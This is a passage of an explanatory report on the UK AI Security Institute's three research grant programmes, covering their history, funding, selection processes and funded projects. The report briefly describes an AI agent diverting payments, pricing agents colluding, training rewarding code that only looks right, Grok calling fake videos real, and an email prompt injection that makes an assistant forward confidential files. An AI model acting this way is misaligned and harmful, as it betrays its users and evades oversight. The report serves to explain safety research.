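# The UK AI Security Institute's research grants and the Alignment Project

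## The institute and its three grant programmes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test advanced AI models, study the harm that people could do with them or that the models could do by themselves, and work on ways to prevent it. Since 2024 AISI has run three programmes that pay outside researchers to study related problems: the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. The first two offered up to £200,000 per project, and the Alignment Project offered up to £1 million. Other governments, philanthropies and AI companies support the Alignment Project alongside the British government.

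### History and place in government

The government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

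On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The abbreviation stayed the same. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, a repost of the announcement by a defence trade association, the new name was to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government also listed the partners AISI would work with, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and promised a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. (The OECD's register of AI policies, under *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), has January 2025 as the date of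 the change, which is a month too early.)

After the institute changed its name, its grant programmes still covered research on whether AI systems do what people want. Less than three weeks after Munich, AISI launched the Challenge Fund. In the press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. The Alignment Project, by far the largest of the three programmes, followed that summer.

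For most of its life, until 2026, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July that year, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the government would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, together with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector. AISI's entry on the government website, *AI Security Institute*, now places it there, though AISI's own home page still described it as part of DSIT as late as October 2026. All three grant programmes date from the DSIT years, so their paperwork carries that department's name and email addresses.

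### What the in-house staff do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. Its recruitment listings from October 2026 show roughly how it divides them up. The "risks" category has one team for cyber and autonomous systems and another for chemical and biological dangers. The "solutions" category has an alignment team and a red team, which deliberately attacks systems to find their weak points. Other staff study how AI influences people, or build the software that the rest depend on.

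Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which a company lets AISI examine a model before the public can use it, and AISI reports the weaknesses it finds. Companies do this voluntarily, since AISI has no legal power to make them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models.

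The staff also publish their own research. In one study they compared the hacking abilities of models whose weights anyone can download with those of closed commercial models. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In another study, published in *Science*, they ran large experiments on how AI chatbots persuade people. The staff also maintain Inspect, a free software framework for testing models. Several other countries' institutes and independent testers use it.

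### How a grant differs from a contract and from in-house research

A government may want an answer to a research question, such as whether a monitoring program can catch an AI agent that hides what it is doing. It can hire people to work on the question, buy the work from a supplier, or give money to someone who already wants to do it.

If AISI does the work in-house, its employees design the study. Their managers can change the question from week to week, and the team can use models that companies have shared with the institute in confidence.

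Under a contract, AISI would specify a product, such as a monitor that catches a given share of hidden actions, and a delivery date, such as June. It would then invite bids and pay the winner for that product. A supplier who delivered something else would be in breach.

Under a grant, a university team proposes the question and the method. AISI pays the team's costs because it wants the research done, and it doesn't receive a product in exchange. If the team works honestly for a year and finds that the monitor it was testing fails, the grant has still achieved its purpose.

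The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the conditions for the Challenge Fund, which include a signed funding agreement, regular progress meetings and monthly payment in arrears, made only after the team has reported on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases, AISI would consider one payment in advance. It also wanted research that would not happen without the grant. This arrangement is close enough to buying a service that the government advertised the fund on its procurement website, where the entry (Contracts Finder, 2025) lists the procedure as "GRANT" and the type of contract as "Not applicable".

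AISI gives up so much control partly because grants can reach people it doesn't know. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Systemic Safety Grants*, it hoped to fund "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". It also wanted to collect ideas from academics, policymakers and entrepreneurs about which problems AI would cause for society. Recruitment and contracts would not do this well, because whoever writes a job advert or a specification has to know roughly what they are looking for.

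### Alignment, AI control and systemic AI safety

Three terms come up constantly in the grant documents.

**Alignment** means getting AI systems to do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human oversight. If someone asks an AI assistant to clear their inbox, an aligned assistant answers the routine messages, flags any that need a decision and files the rest. A misaligned one might delete everything, which meets the literal request but isn't what the person wanted. Alignment research aims to build systems that reliably behave like the first assistant, including on tasks too long or difficult for a person to check. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* similarly defines alignment as making powerful systems reliably act as people intend, "without unintended or harmful behaviours".

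**AI control** means measures that keep an AI system from causing harm even if it is misaligned. For example, a company might let an AI agent draft payments but not send them. A separate program checks every draft, and a member of staff must approve any payment above £1,000. The company doesn't have to know whether the agent is trustworthy, because an agent that tried to divert money would have little success. The Challenge Fund called for controls of this kind that let humans monitor autonomous systems and step in.

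**Systemic AI safety** aims to safeguard "the societal systems and critical infrastructure into which AI is being deployed", according to AISI's one-sentence definition, preserved in C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice for Cambridge researchers. This work doesn't require changing the AI model. Suppose every hospital in a region schedules its operations with the same AI program. Even if the program works exactly as its makers intended, all the hospitals will be stuck when it goes down. A researcher in this field would ask how many hospitals should depend on one supplier, or how staff can stay practised at scheduling by hand.

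These areas overlap. The payment checks in the second example protect a company from a bad agent, and would also make the financial system sturdier if every bank adopted them. AISI's programmes overlap too, particularly the Challenge Fund, which took proposals on both critical infrastructure and human oversight.

### The three programmes side by side

AISI's first grant programme funded research on systemic safety. AISI announced it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but applications did not open until 15 October. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explains that AISI had until then concentrated on the models themselves, while the risk to people also depends on the systems in which the models operate. AISI ran the call with two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Researchers in any field could apply,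 and a university, business or charity in the UK could hold the grant.

This programme's total was £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. The £4 million figure fits the rest of the record, since 20 grants at the £200,000 ceiling would total that amount.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. It kept the £200,000 ceiling but replaced the focus on society with a broad list of security problems. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025, with a narrower subject and much more money. It launched with £15 million (Research Connect, *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*), and the sum grew as more backers joined.

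| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2024 (applications from 15 October 2024) | 5 March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Announced sum | £8.5 million, of which £4 million for a first phase | £5 million | Over £15 million, later over £27 million |
| Grant size | Up to £200,000, over 12 months | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could apply | UK universities, businesses, civil society groups and public bodies | Universities and non-profits in any country | Researchers from any discipline, in the UK or abroad |
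| Research aim | Make society and infrastructure more resilient to AI risks | Answer open questions in AI security, including misuse, critical systems and human oversight | Make advanced AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control |
| Number of awards | 20 | Room for 25 to 100, depending on grant size | Over 60 |
| Status, December 2026 | Closed since 26 November 2024 | Closed since 1 August 2025 | Closed |

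The three sums are not quite comparable. The government said it would make £8.5 million and £5 million available for the earlier programmes, whereas the Alignment Project awarded £27 million in its first round, including contributions from outside backers. Still, the Alignment Project operates on a larger scale. Its awards average about £450,000 across 60 projects, more than twice the largest grant that either earlier programme could make.

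The rules on where applicants could be based also changed. A team in Toronto could join a systemic safety project only as a partner of a British organisation, but it could apply to the Challenge Fund in its own right. Cummings (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that the first round of the Alignment Project reached eight countries.

### Whether any programme is open now

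None of the three programmes is taking applications, and AISI appears not to have opened a new call as of early December 2026. AISI last addressed the subject in August or earlier, when it said that the Alignment Project was closed and that it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026. It expected to run further academic grant programmes but gave no date. In March, a second round was still due that summer.

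AISI as a whole is not short of money. In October 2026 the Treasury promised it an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), about three times the announced sums of all three grant programmes combined. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, which could include research grants but doesn't commit AISI to any. The same package contains a £25 million "challenge fund" for British AI and cyber security firms. That fund is part of a separate cyber-defence scheme, the National Cyber Shield, and is unrelated to AISI's Challenge Fund.

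## Systemic Safety Grants: research on AI's risks to society and infrastructure

The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced AISI's first grant programme at a summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. It would provide up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Shahar Avin would lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, an AISI research director. Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who had previously worked at Google, was joining AISI on secondment.

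In guidance published the same day, the AI Safety Institute called the awards "fast grants". Applications opened nearly five months later, on 15 October, and the grants' name no longer included "fast". By then Labour had won a general election and Peter Kyle had replaced Donelan. Kyle presented the grants mainly as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, arguing that people would accept it sooner if they trusted it.

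The partners also changed. In May the government had named UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for public research funding, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Its October announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, instead named two parts of UKRI: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports research in business. A team at the Turing Institute, which was no longer listed as a partner, later won one of the grants.

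### Making society safer without changing the model

AISI asked applicants to work on the context in which AI models are used, rather than on the models themselves. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates this with misinformation. A project on how people could come to trust legitimate digital content, even while AI outputs stayed unreliable, was in scope, but one that fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to make its answers more factual was not.

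Deepfakes best illustrate the case for this approach. A fake video of a politician does little harm until a platform carries it and people believe it, so a defence can also work at either of those points. A safeguard inside a model covers only that model, and someone refused by one video generator can try another, or download an open model and remove its safeguards. If a platform slows the spread of unverified videos after a terrorist attack, it slows fakes from every generator, as well as those made in ordinary editing software. The government gave the same example in Seoul, describing research on how to intervene on the platforms that spread fake images rather than on the models that generate them.

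The AI Security Institute (AISI) described systemic safety research as complementary to its in-house testing, because testing measures the threat and systemic research measures how exposed the target is. For example, a test might show that a model can help an attacker break into the software that controls substations on an energy grid. AISI could then press the company to train the model to refuse, but other models will soon have the same ability. Researchers on a systemic project would investigate which substations run the vulnerable software and how quickly operators could isolate one. They might also try using AI to find the weak points before an attacker does.

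In finance, AI agents that each pass every safety test on their own may still cause harm when they interact. For example, two banks' pricing agents could learn from each other's behaviour that both earn more when neither undercuts the other. AISI warned applicants that AI tools might collude or trade on inside information without any human intending it, and that many tools could fail together. It suggested simulating such failures and monitoring markets in real time. It also raised the idea of "circuit-breaking" algorithms, which resemble the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

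One weakness of this approach is that it needs many more people to act. A single company can retrain a model, but making a country resilient to deepfakes takes platforms, broadcasters, police forces and schools, and some of them have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Progress is also harder to measure, because researchers have no standard test of a society's resilience to run before and after a change. AISI didn't claim to have solved either problem. It asked for ideas, assuming that AI would spread quickly over the next two to five years, and said that future risks were largely unknown.

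### Conditions of the grants

According to AISI's FAQ for applicants, the project lead had to work for an eligible British organisation, so an independent researcher without an employer couldn't apply. A foreign researcher could be a co-lead but couldn't take over if the British lead stepped down. At most 30% of the money could go abroad, or £60,000 of a full £200,000 grant.

The funders monitored these grants fairly closely for their size. Each team had to report every quarter against measures it had agreed at the start, and tell the funders if its spending differed from its yearly plan by more than 5%. It also had to attend AISI's workshops and write a final report. The funders could stop paying if the reports were late or poor. They would allow extensions only in circumstances covered by equality law, and a team that overspent had to cover the excess from other funds.

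Researchers kept the rights to whatever they produced, as long as they made every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and released any software under an open-source licence. AISI wanted governments to be able to adopt new tools quickly, and the licence removed one obstacle. AISI also offered computing resources to teams that needed them.

### From over 300 applications to 20 awards

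More than 300 applications arrived by the deadline of 26 November 2024. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the two-stage assessment, and AISI made the final choice.

In the first stage, reviewers from outside AISI and UKRI scored the applications. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), the notice that recruited them, scheduled the reviews for 28 November to 5 December and estimated about three hours of work per person. More than 150 people took part, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. If they kept to the estimate, they spent about 450 hours in total, or about an hour and a half per application, shared among all its reviewers. That is enough time to reject weak proposals, but not much for ranking good ones in fields as different as telecoms and law.

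The organisers seem to have expected this difficulty, because they reserved the right to use "partial randomisation" at this stage. Funders who do this usually accept the proposals that reviewers clearly favour, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest, where small differences in score mean little. AISI didn't mention a lottery when it announced the results, so it may not have held one.

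The reviewers' scores produced a shortlist of 82 applicants, who had until 9 January 2025 to supply a detailed budget and information about their partners. An expert panel then judged the proposals on merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group and a member of EPSRC. AISI chose from the panel's recommendations based partly on the programme's objectives, so it could pick a balanced set of topics rather than the 20 highest-scoring proposals. About one in four applicants reached the shortlist and about one in four of those won a grant, so under 7% of all applicants were funded.

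### The 20 projects

The winning teams and their subjects were as follows.

| Host organisations | Subject |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents |
| University of Oxford, McGill University, Mila | AI agents for checking the reliability of information |
| University of Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | Models that work out where a photograph was taken |
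| University of Glasgow, University of Edinburgh | AI in smart wearable devices |
| University of Oxford | Safety of AI agents that work in a computer's operating system |
| University of Edinburgh | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games |
| King's College London | Cooperation within groups of AI agents |
| University of Leeds | AI agents in telecom networks |
| Imperial College London | Running AI models confidentially and verifiably |
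| University of Edinburgh | AI guidance on investment strategies |
| Newton's Tree | Oversight of language models in clinical use |
| Ulster University | AI agents in judicial decisions |
| Coventry University | Synthetic data in the development of autonomous vehicles |
| Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | AI in high-hazard environments |
| University of Nottingham | Investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them |
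| University of Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin University | Ethics and safety of AI in the public sector |
| King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Skills for working safely with AI-driven physical systems |
| Queen Mary University of London | Workplace capabilities for countering AI risks |
| University of East Anglia, University of Sussex | Resilience and accountability in the use of AI |
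| University of Oxford | How AI should handle hard choices |

University teams won 17 of the 20 grants, although businesses, charities and public bodies could also apply. None of the project titles mentions energy, even though the government's publicity for the programme did.

**Disinformation in a crisis.** The team at the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security compared how people had used AI tools in a series of recent crises, to learn how AI-generated falsehoods could feed public disorder in the hours after an attack or during a riot or war. Stockwell (2025) gave some early findings to the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, most of the AI-generated material exaggerated one side's military strength. Iran's supreme leader posted a synthetic image of missile strikes that drew more than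 6 million views, and Israel's foreign minister shared an AI-generated clip that made the bombing of a Tehran prison look far more precise than it was. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that several fake videos were real, including some of missiles hitting Israeli cities, while residents were looking for information about safe areas.

The centre's full report, published in February 2026, counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI played such a part (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). One was the rioting that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026) reports that the website that first published a false name for the suspect had been set up to make money,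 and that AI generated part of the false news that circulated. Chatbots also dismissed real footage as fake. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* describes how Grok did this with a police video of a London protest, in a post that 2 million people saw.

Most of the team's recommendations concern institutions. The researchers want the government to have a response plan for AI-driven falsehoods in a crisis, arguing that existing plans can't cope with their speed and scale (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They also want chatbots to warn users that answers about an unfolding incident may be wrong. The cases are good evidence that AI-generated falsehoods now appear in wars, riots and terrorist attacks, but counting crises can't separate their effect from that of ordinary rumour. It is also unclear which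 remedies work. Stockwell acknowledged that more research was needed and pointed to services such as a fact-checking chatbot in Taiwan's LINE messaging app, which handled more than 230,000 queries during the Covid-19 pandemic.

**Rating the credibility of websites.** The team from Oxford, McGill and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, studied the related problem of how to tell automatically whether a website is reliable, without checking each of its claims. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang et al., 2025) maps the web for each month from October to December 2024, around the US elections. Each map covers at least 45 million websites, the text on their pages and about a billion links between them. The sites a website is linked with can offer clues to its reliability.

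The researchers then trained models to predict the scores, from 0 to 1, that experts had given to 11,520 news and information sites. The baseline method was off by 0.162 on average. A model that used only the text was off by 0.118 in the December data. Adding links reduced the error to 0.111, and averaging over three months reduced it to 0.107. Most of the improvement came from the text. Even the best model was off by more than 0.5 in its worst case, enough to rate a trustworthy site as dubious.

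In a second experiment, models only had to classify sites as credible or not, and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. This is less impressive as a result about misinformation than it looks, because about 650,000 of the 662,575 labelled sites came from collections built for detecting phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. Fewer than 5,000 came from lists of misinformation sites. When the researchers trained a model on the misinformation labels alone and tested it on all types of site, it got 47% right, which is worse than random guessing. The link patterns also changed quickly. A model that used only links fell from 73% accuracy in October to 47.5% on November's data, while one that also used the text stayed at about 81%. The dataset is free to download and may prove more useful than these first models.

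**Finding people from their photographs.** The Southampton project studied a threat to privacy from AI models that can use what is visible in a photo to work out where it was taken. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) took photos from four collections, removed any location data stored in the files, and asked 25 models for their best guess of where the photos were taken. They then measured how far each guess was from the true location.

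OpenAI's GPT-4.1 located 61% of pictures resembling social media posts to within one kilometre, compared with 36% for the best model with downloadable weights. GPT-4.1 was also the most accurate on street-level images from around the world, but it located only 11.6% of them to within 100 kilometres. Much of the difference is probably due to text, which appeared in about 85% of the social-media-like pictures, and to the kinds of images in the models' training data. The researchers concluded that the models are good at locating pictures that would help a stalker but poor at locating scenes that would matter for disaster response. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

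Refusals gave inconsistent protection. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location in about three-fifths of cases, mostly because it declined to answer, but the same company's GPT-4.1 always gave one. The project's full title includes mitigating the risk as well as assessing it, but this paper only calls for safeguards and better protection for users, and doesn't test any.

**Infrastructure and workplaces.** The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, studied how to use AI safely at high-hazard sites and can use its findings in inspections. At Nottingham, Carl Macrae set out to develop ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, as accident investigators do in aviation. The Leeds team examined how AI agents make decisions and cooperate in telecom networks, where agents that each behave sensibly might still disrupt the service when they interact. At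 Imperial, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi worked on a framework for running AI models in sealed compartments to keep private data confidential.

One award seems to go beyond the programme's definition. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford, studied hard choices. Chang has argued that two options, such as two careers, can be "on a par": neither is better, but they aren't equally good, so a small pay rise in one doesn't settle the choice. An AI system that gives every option a single score can't represent this. AISI hoped that better decision theory would lead AI systems to make safer choices. That would mean changing the AI itself, which AISI had told applicants was outside the programme's scope.

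### The second phase that never opened

The first phase accounted for £4 million of the £8.5 million that Donelan had announced. AISI has not published the size of each award, so spending may have been lower. The other £4.5 million was meant for later phases, which AISI and its partners promised several times. In Seoul the UK government said the most promising proposals would develop into longer-term projects and could receive further funding. In October 2024 it said the additional cash would follow "in due course", while UKRI told prospective reviewers to expect future rounds with larger awards. In its list of questions and answers for applicants, AISI said more information on how to get this money would come later.

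There is no public record that the AI Security Institute went ahead with the second phase. The Institute updated its grants page around the middle of 2025 to say that the application window had closed and the 20 projects were under way, but it did not mention a second phase. It has published no later call for systemic safety proposals and no list of larger follow-on grants. It also has not announced that it cancelled the second phase or moved the £4.5 million elsewhere.

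The money may have gone into other programmes. The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, included a strand on societal resilience, so it may have served part of the second phase's purpose, though no published document connects the two budgets. Timing may also have been a factor. AISI had said it would use the results of the first phase to decide what to fund in the second, and the first-phase grants were due to run from February 2025 to February 2026. By the time they ended, AISI had put far more money into alignment.

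The lack of a second phase also makes the first harder to judge. AISI's two main criteria for the first phase's success were whether the grantees and others came to share an understanding of systemic AI safety, and whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants in phase two. A team whose pilot study identified such a direction had no larger systemic safety grant to apply for.

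## The Challenge Fund: small grants for open security questions

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, a month before it named the winners of the Systemic Safety Grants. The government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, gave the fund's total as £5 million. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Businesses could hold a Systemic Safety Grant but were not eligible for the Challenge Fund.

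The press release presented the fund mainly as a way to build public trust in AI and so speed up its adoption, much as Peter Kyle had presented the earlier grants. AISI's researchers gave a different reason in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published six days after the launch. They argued that AI systems were becoming more capable faster than anyone was learning to make them safe. AISI wanted more researchers working on the problem than it could employ, and the fund was one way to get them.

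### The four research areas

Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. AISI also accepted proposals on other subjects.

One open question for applicants was how to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download and alter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine several safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking suspicious conversations, reserving the most capable version for vetted users and fixing weaknesses as they come to light. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy on their own hardware, where nobody monitors or vets them. The trained refusals remain, but users can remove them by training the model a little further.

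A possible answer is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. AISI later tested this on open-weight protein models, a type of AI used in biology. It reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects might not survive further training, so the question is still open.

AISI also wanted better defences against attacks by third parties. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it forwards the user's confidential files, even though neither the user nor the assistant's developer intended any harm. Attackers can also plant material in a model's training data.

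In control, a typical question was how people can monitor an autonomous system well enough to step in before it causes harm.

One alignment question was how to correctly reward an AI system for work that people can't efficiently judge. Developers train models partly by rating their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. If a model writes a 50,000-line program and a reviewer has one day to check it, she will probably approve it as long as it looks right. Training will then reinforce programs that look right, whether or not they are. Methods for dealing with this problem are called scalable oversight.

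Such methods are hard to test, because nobody knows the right answer on the tasks that matter most. AISI was interested in ways around this problem, including "sandwiching", which uses tasks that an expert can check but a novice can't. Novices supervise a model using the new method, and researchers compare the novices' judgements with the expert's. If they are close, the method may also help experts supervise models that know more than they do. This evidence is indirect, because a model more capable than any expert might make kinds of mistakes that the test didn't include.

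Societal resilience was the area closest to the Systemic Safety Grants. AISI uses the term for the risks that arise as advanced AI spreads and interacts with the economy and society. The fund's publicity mentioned financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. A team might study, for example, how an electricity grid would cope if several suppliers' forecasting tools made the same mistake at the same time.

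In June 2025, while the fund was open, AISI published a new list of priorities that more closely followed the research agenda it had released in May. Anyone who had applied in the first three months had used the older list. AISI invited both new and previous applicants to apply.

### From expression of interest to payment

Applicants began with an eligibility statement and a short outline of the project, called an expression of interest. This let AISI turn down unsuitable ideas before anyone had spent weeks on a full proposal. AISI counted its response time from the day each application arrived, so teams could apply when they were ready instead of waiting for a common deadline.

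Shortlisted applicants then worked with a Research Sponsor, an AISI researcher who helped them improve and complete the full application. A sponsor might point out that a proposed safeguard needed testing against a stronger attack, or that someone had already run a similar experiment. This help is most valuable to people who are new to AI security and don't know what specialists would object to. It can also make proposals more alike, because an applicant who wants £200,000 has little reason to argue with an adviser from the organisation awarding it, even when the adviser is wrong. AISI kept the arrangement for the Alignment Project, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AISI, 2025) allowed four weeks for it.

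AISI then made its decision, and successful teams could expect to start within four weeks of signing a funding agreement. In some cases AISI could also provide computing power.

AISI's first published timetable was slow. After applicants complained, AISI shortened every stage, as the following table shows. The last column gives the planned timetable for the Systemic Safety Grants, counted from their deadline.

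| Stage | Challenge Fund at launch | Challenge Fund as revised | Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Within 12 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| Completing the application | 4 to 6 weeks | About 2 weeks | Up to 4 weeks |
| Final decision | Within 12 weeks | Within 4 weeks | About 1 week |
| Longest total | 30 weeks | 10 weeks | About 7 weeks |

A team that applied in March to study the safeguards of the newest models might have waited thirty weeks, until October, to hear back. By then, companies would have replaced some of those models.

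AISI also improved its payment terms. It had originally planned to pay at the end of a project, after approving a final report, and to consider earlier part payments only case by case. A large university could have covered its costs until then, but a non-profit with three employees would have had to find a year's salaries elsewhere, and might never have recovered them if AISI had rejected the report. From June 2025 AISI paid monthly in arrears, against milestones agreed in advance, so a small organisation needed enough cash for only the first month or two rather than the whole project.

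Milestones suit some kinds of research better than others. A team can promise to finish a dataset by May or run an experiment by July, and it can still meet both targets if the experiment fails. A proof is harder to promise by a certain date, so a team working on alignment theory would have to define its milestones loosely, perhaps as a written account of what it had tried.

AISI published a second notice for the fund on Contracts Finder on 3 July and stopped taking applications on 1 August. The Alignment Project had opened two days earlier and offered much larger grants for one of the fund's four subjects.

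### Closer to AISI's own work than the Systemic Safety Grants

A systemic safety project could spend at most 30% of its grant abroad, whereas a Challenge Fund project could take place entirely outside Britain. This makes sense because someone who studies how British hospitals or regulators should prepare for AI needs access to them, and is usually in Britain. A method for protecting a model from hidden instructions works the same way everywhere, and the few people who specialise in such methods are scattered around the world. AISI can use the results of research it funds in California or Singapore as easily as if the work had been done in London.

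The Challenge Fund was more flexible than the Systemic Safety Grants, because teams could apply when they had an idea. The systemic grants had a single deadline, in November 2024, and their next phase never opened. But the Challenge Fund was not clearly faster. At launch its timetable was about four times as long as the one for the systemic grants, and even the revised version could take three weeks longer.

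AISI was also much more involved in choosing and shaping Challenge Fund projects than it had been with the Systemic Safety Grants. For those grants, outsiders assessed the applications, AISI made its choice only at the end, and it did not let applicants change their proposals after submitting them. AISI's outline of the Challenge Fund process includes no outside reviewers. Its staff advised on proposals between the two stages and met the teams during the research.

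This closeness probably improved some of the proposals, and safeguards specialists can judge safeguards work better than a general panel can. But it also removed the check that outside reviewers provide, since they may notice when AISI overlooks a good idea or overrates a weak one.

The subjects were also close to AISI's own. The Systemic Safety Grants had extended its work into areas it knew less well, such as telecoms and the law. Three of the Challenge Fund's four areas were about models and the measures around them, and AISI had in-house teams for all three. It advertised jobs in those teams in the March 2025 article that explained the fund. It also told applicants that their findings could feed into its testing of real models and its advice to government.

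Grantees' results were therefore more likely to be used. AISI could, for example, add a new way to attack a safeguard directly to its next round of tests. But a fund designed around AISI's current questions is less likely to reveal questions it has missed. Finding those was one of the main purposes of the earlier programme.

### No public list of recipients

AISI has not announced who received money from the Challenge Fund, how many grants it made or how much of the £5 million it spent.

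The government had said it would announce the successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, or by 28 May 2025. This was unrealistic because AISI's timetable allowed 12 weeks for shortlisting alone. In June AISI reported that it had received more than a hundred applications from Britain and abroad, but named no winners. Under the revised timetable, the last applicants should have had an answer by about 10 October. The government edited both procurement notices on 27 October, and Contracts Finder (2025) still lists the fund as a closed opportunity with no recipients.

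AISI announced the projects funded by its other two programmes on its blog, 20 on systemic safety in April 2025 and 60 on alignment in February 2026. By late October 2026 the blog had no such post for the Challenge Fund, and none devoted to the research that the fund paid for.

Some recipients may be traceable in other ways, because universities often announce their grants and researchers usually thank their funders in their papers. But a list compiled this way would give a flattering picture of the fund, because it would leave out projects that failed or never published anything. It also wouldn't show how AISI divided the money among the four areas.

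A list of the winners and their subjects would be especially useful here because AISI helped to write the proposals from which it then chose. Outsiders could judge whether AISI had backed a wide range of ideas or mostly those that resembled its own, and whether opening the fund to the whole world had led to many grants outside Britain. Competition was probably weaker than for the Systemic Safety Grants, where under 7% of applicants succeeded. Even if the Challenge Fund had received 200 applications by August, £5 million would have paid for at least 25 of them, or one in eight.

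Some of the projects may be sensitive. AISI would have good reason not to describe a new method for removing a model's safeguards before companies had a defence against it. It could still publish the names of the institutions and the size of each grant, which would reveal little to an attacker.

The government's routine spending data may not fill the gap either. Departments publish individual payments above £25,000, but a £200,000 grant paid in 12 equal monthly instalments would come to less than £17,000 a payment.

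## Who pays for the Alignment Project, and in what form

AISI started and runs the Alignment Project, but other governments, charities, investors and AI companies help pay for it. AISI calls this group the coalition. It had nine members besides AISI when the project opened on 30 July 2025, and six more joined on 19 February 2026. Over the same period, the announced funding rose from over £15 million to over £27 million. Only Canada's, Amazon's and OpenAI's contributions have published figures.

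### The backers

The names in the table come from two UK government press releases, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* and, seven months later, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The amounts come from those releases and the members' own announcements.

| Backer | Joined | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
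| AISI | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Cash grants, and advice from its researchers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research charity | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million | Cash grants, for Canadian projects only |
| UKRI | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
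| Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business | July 2025 | Up to £5 million | Compute credits |
| Anthropic, an AI company | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Probably compute credits; any cash undisclosed |
| Halcyon Futures, a non-profit that supports new AI safety organisations | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
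| Safe AI Fund, a venture capital fund | July 2025 | Undisclosed | Probably investment in start-ups |
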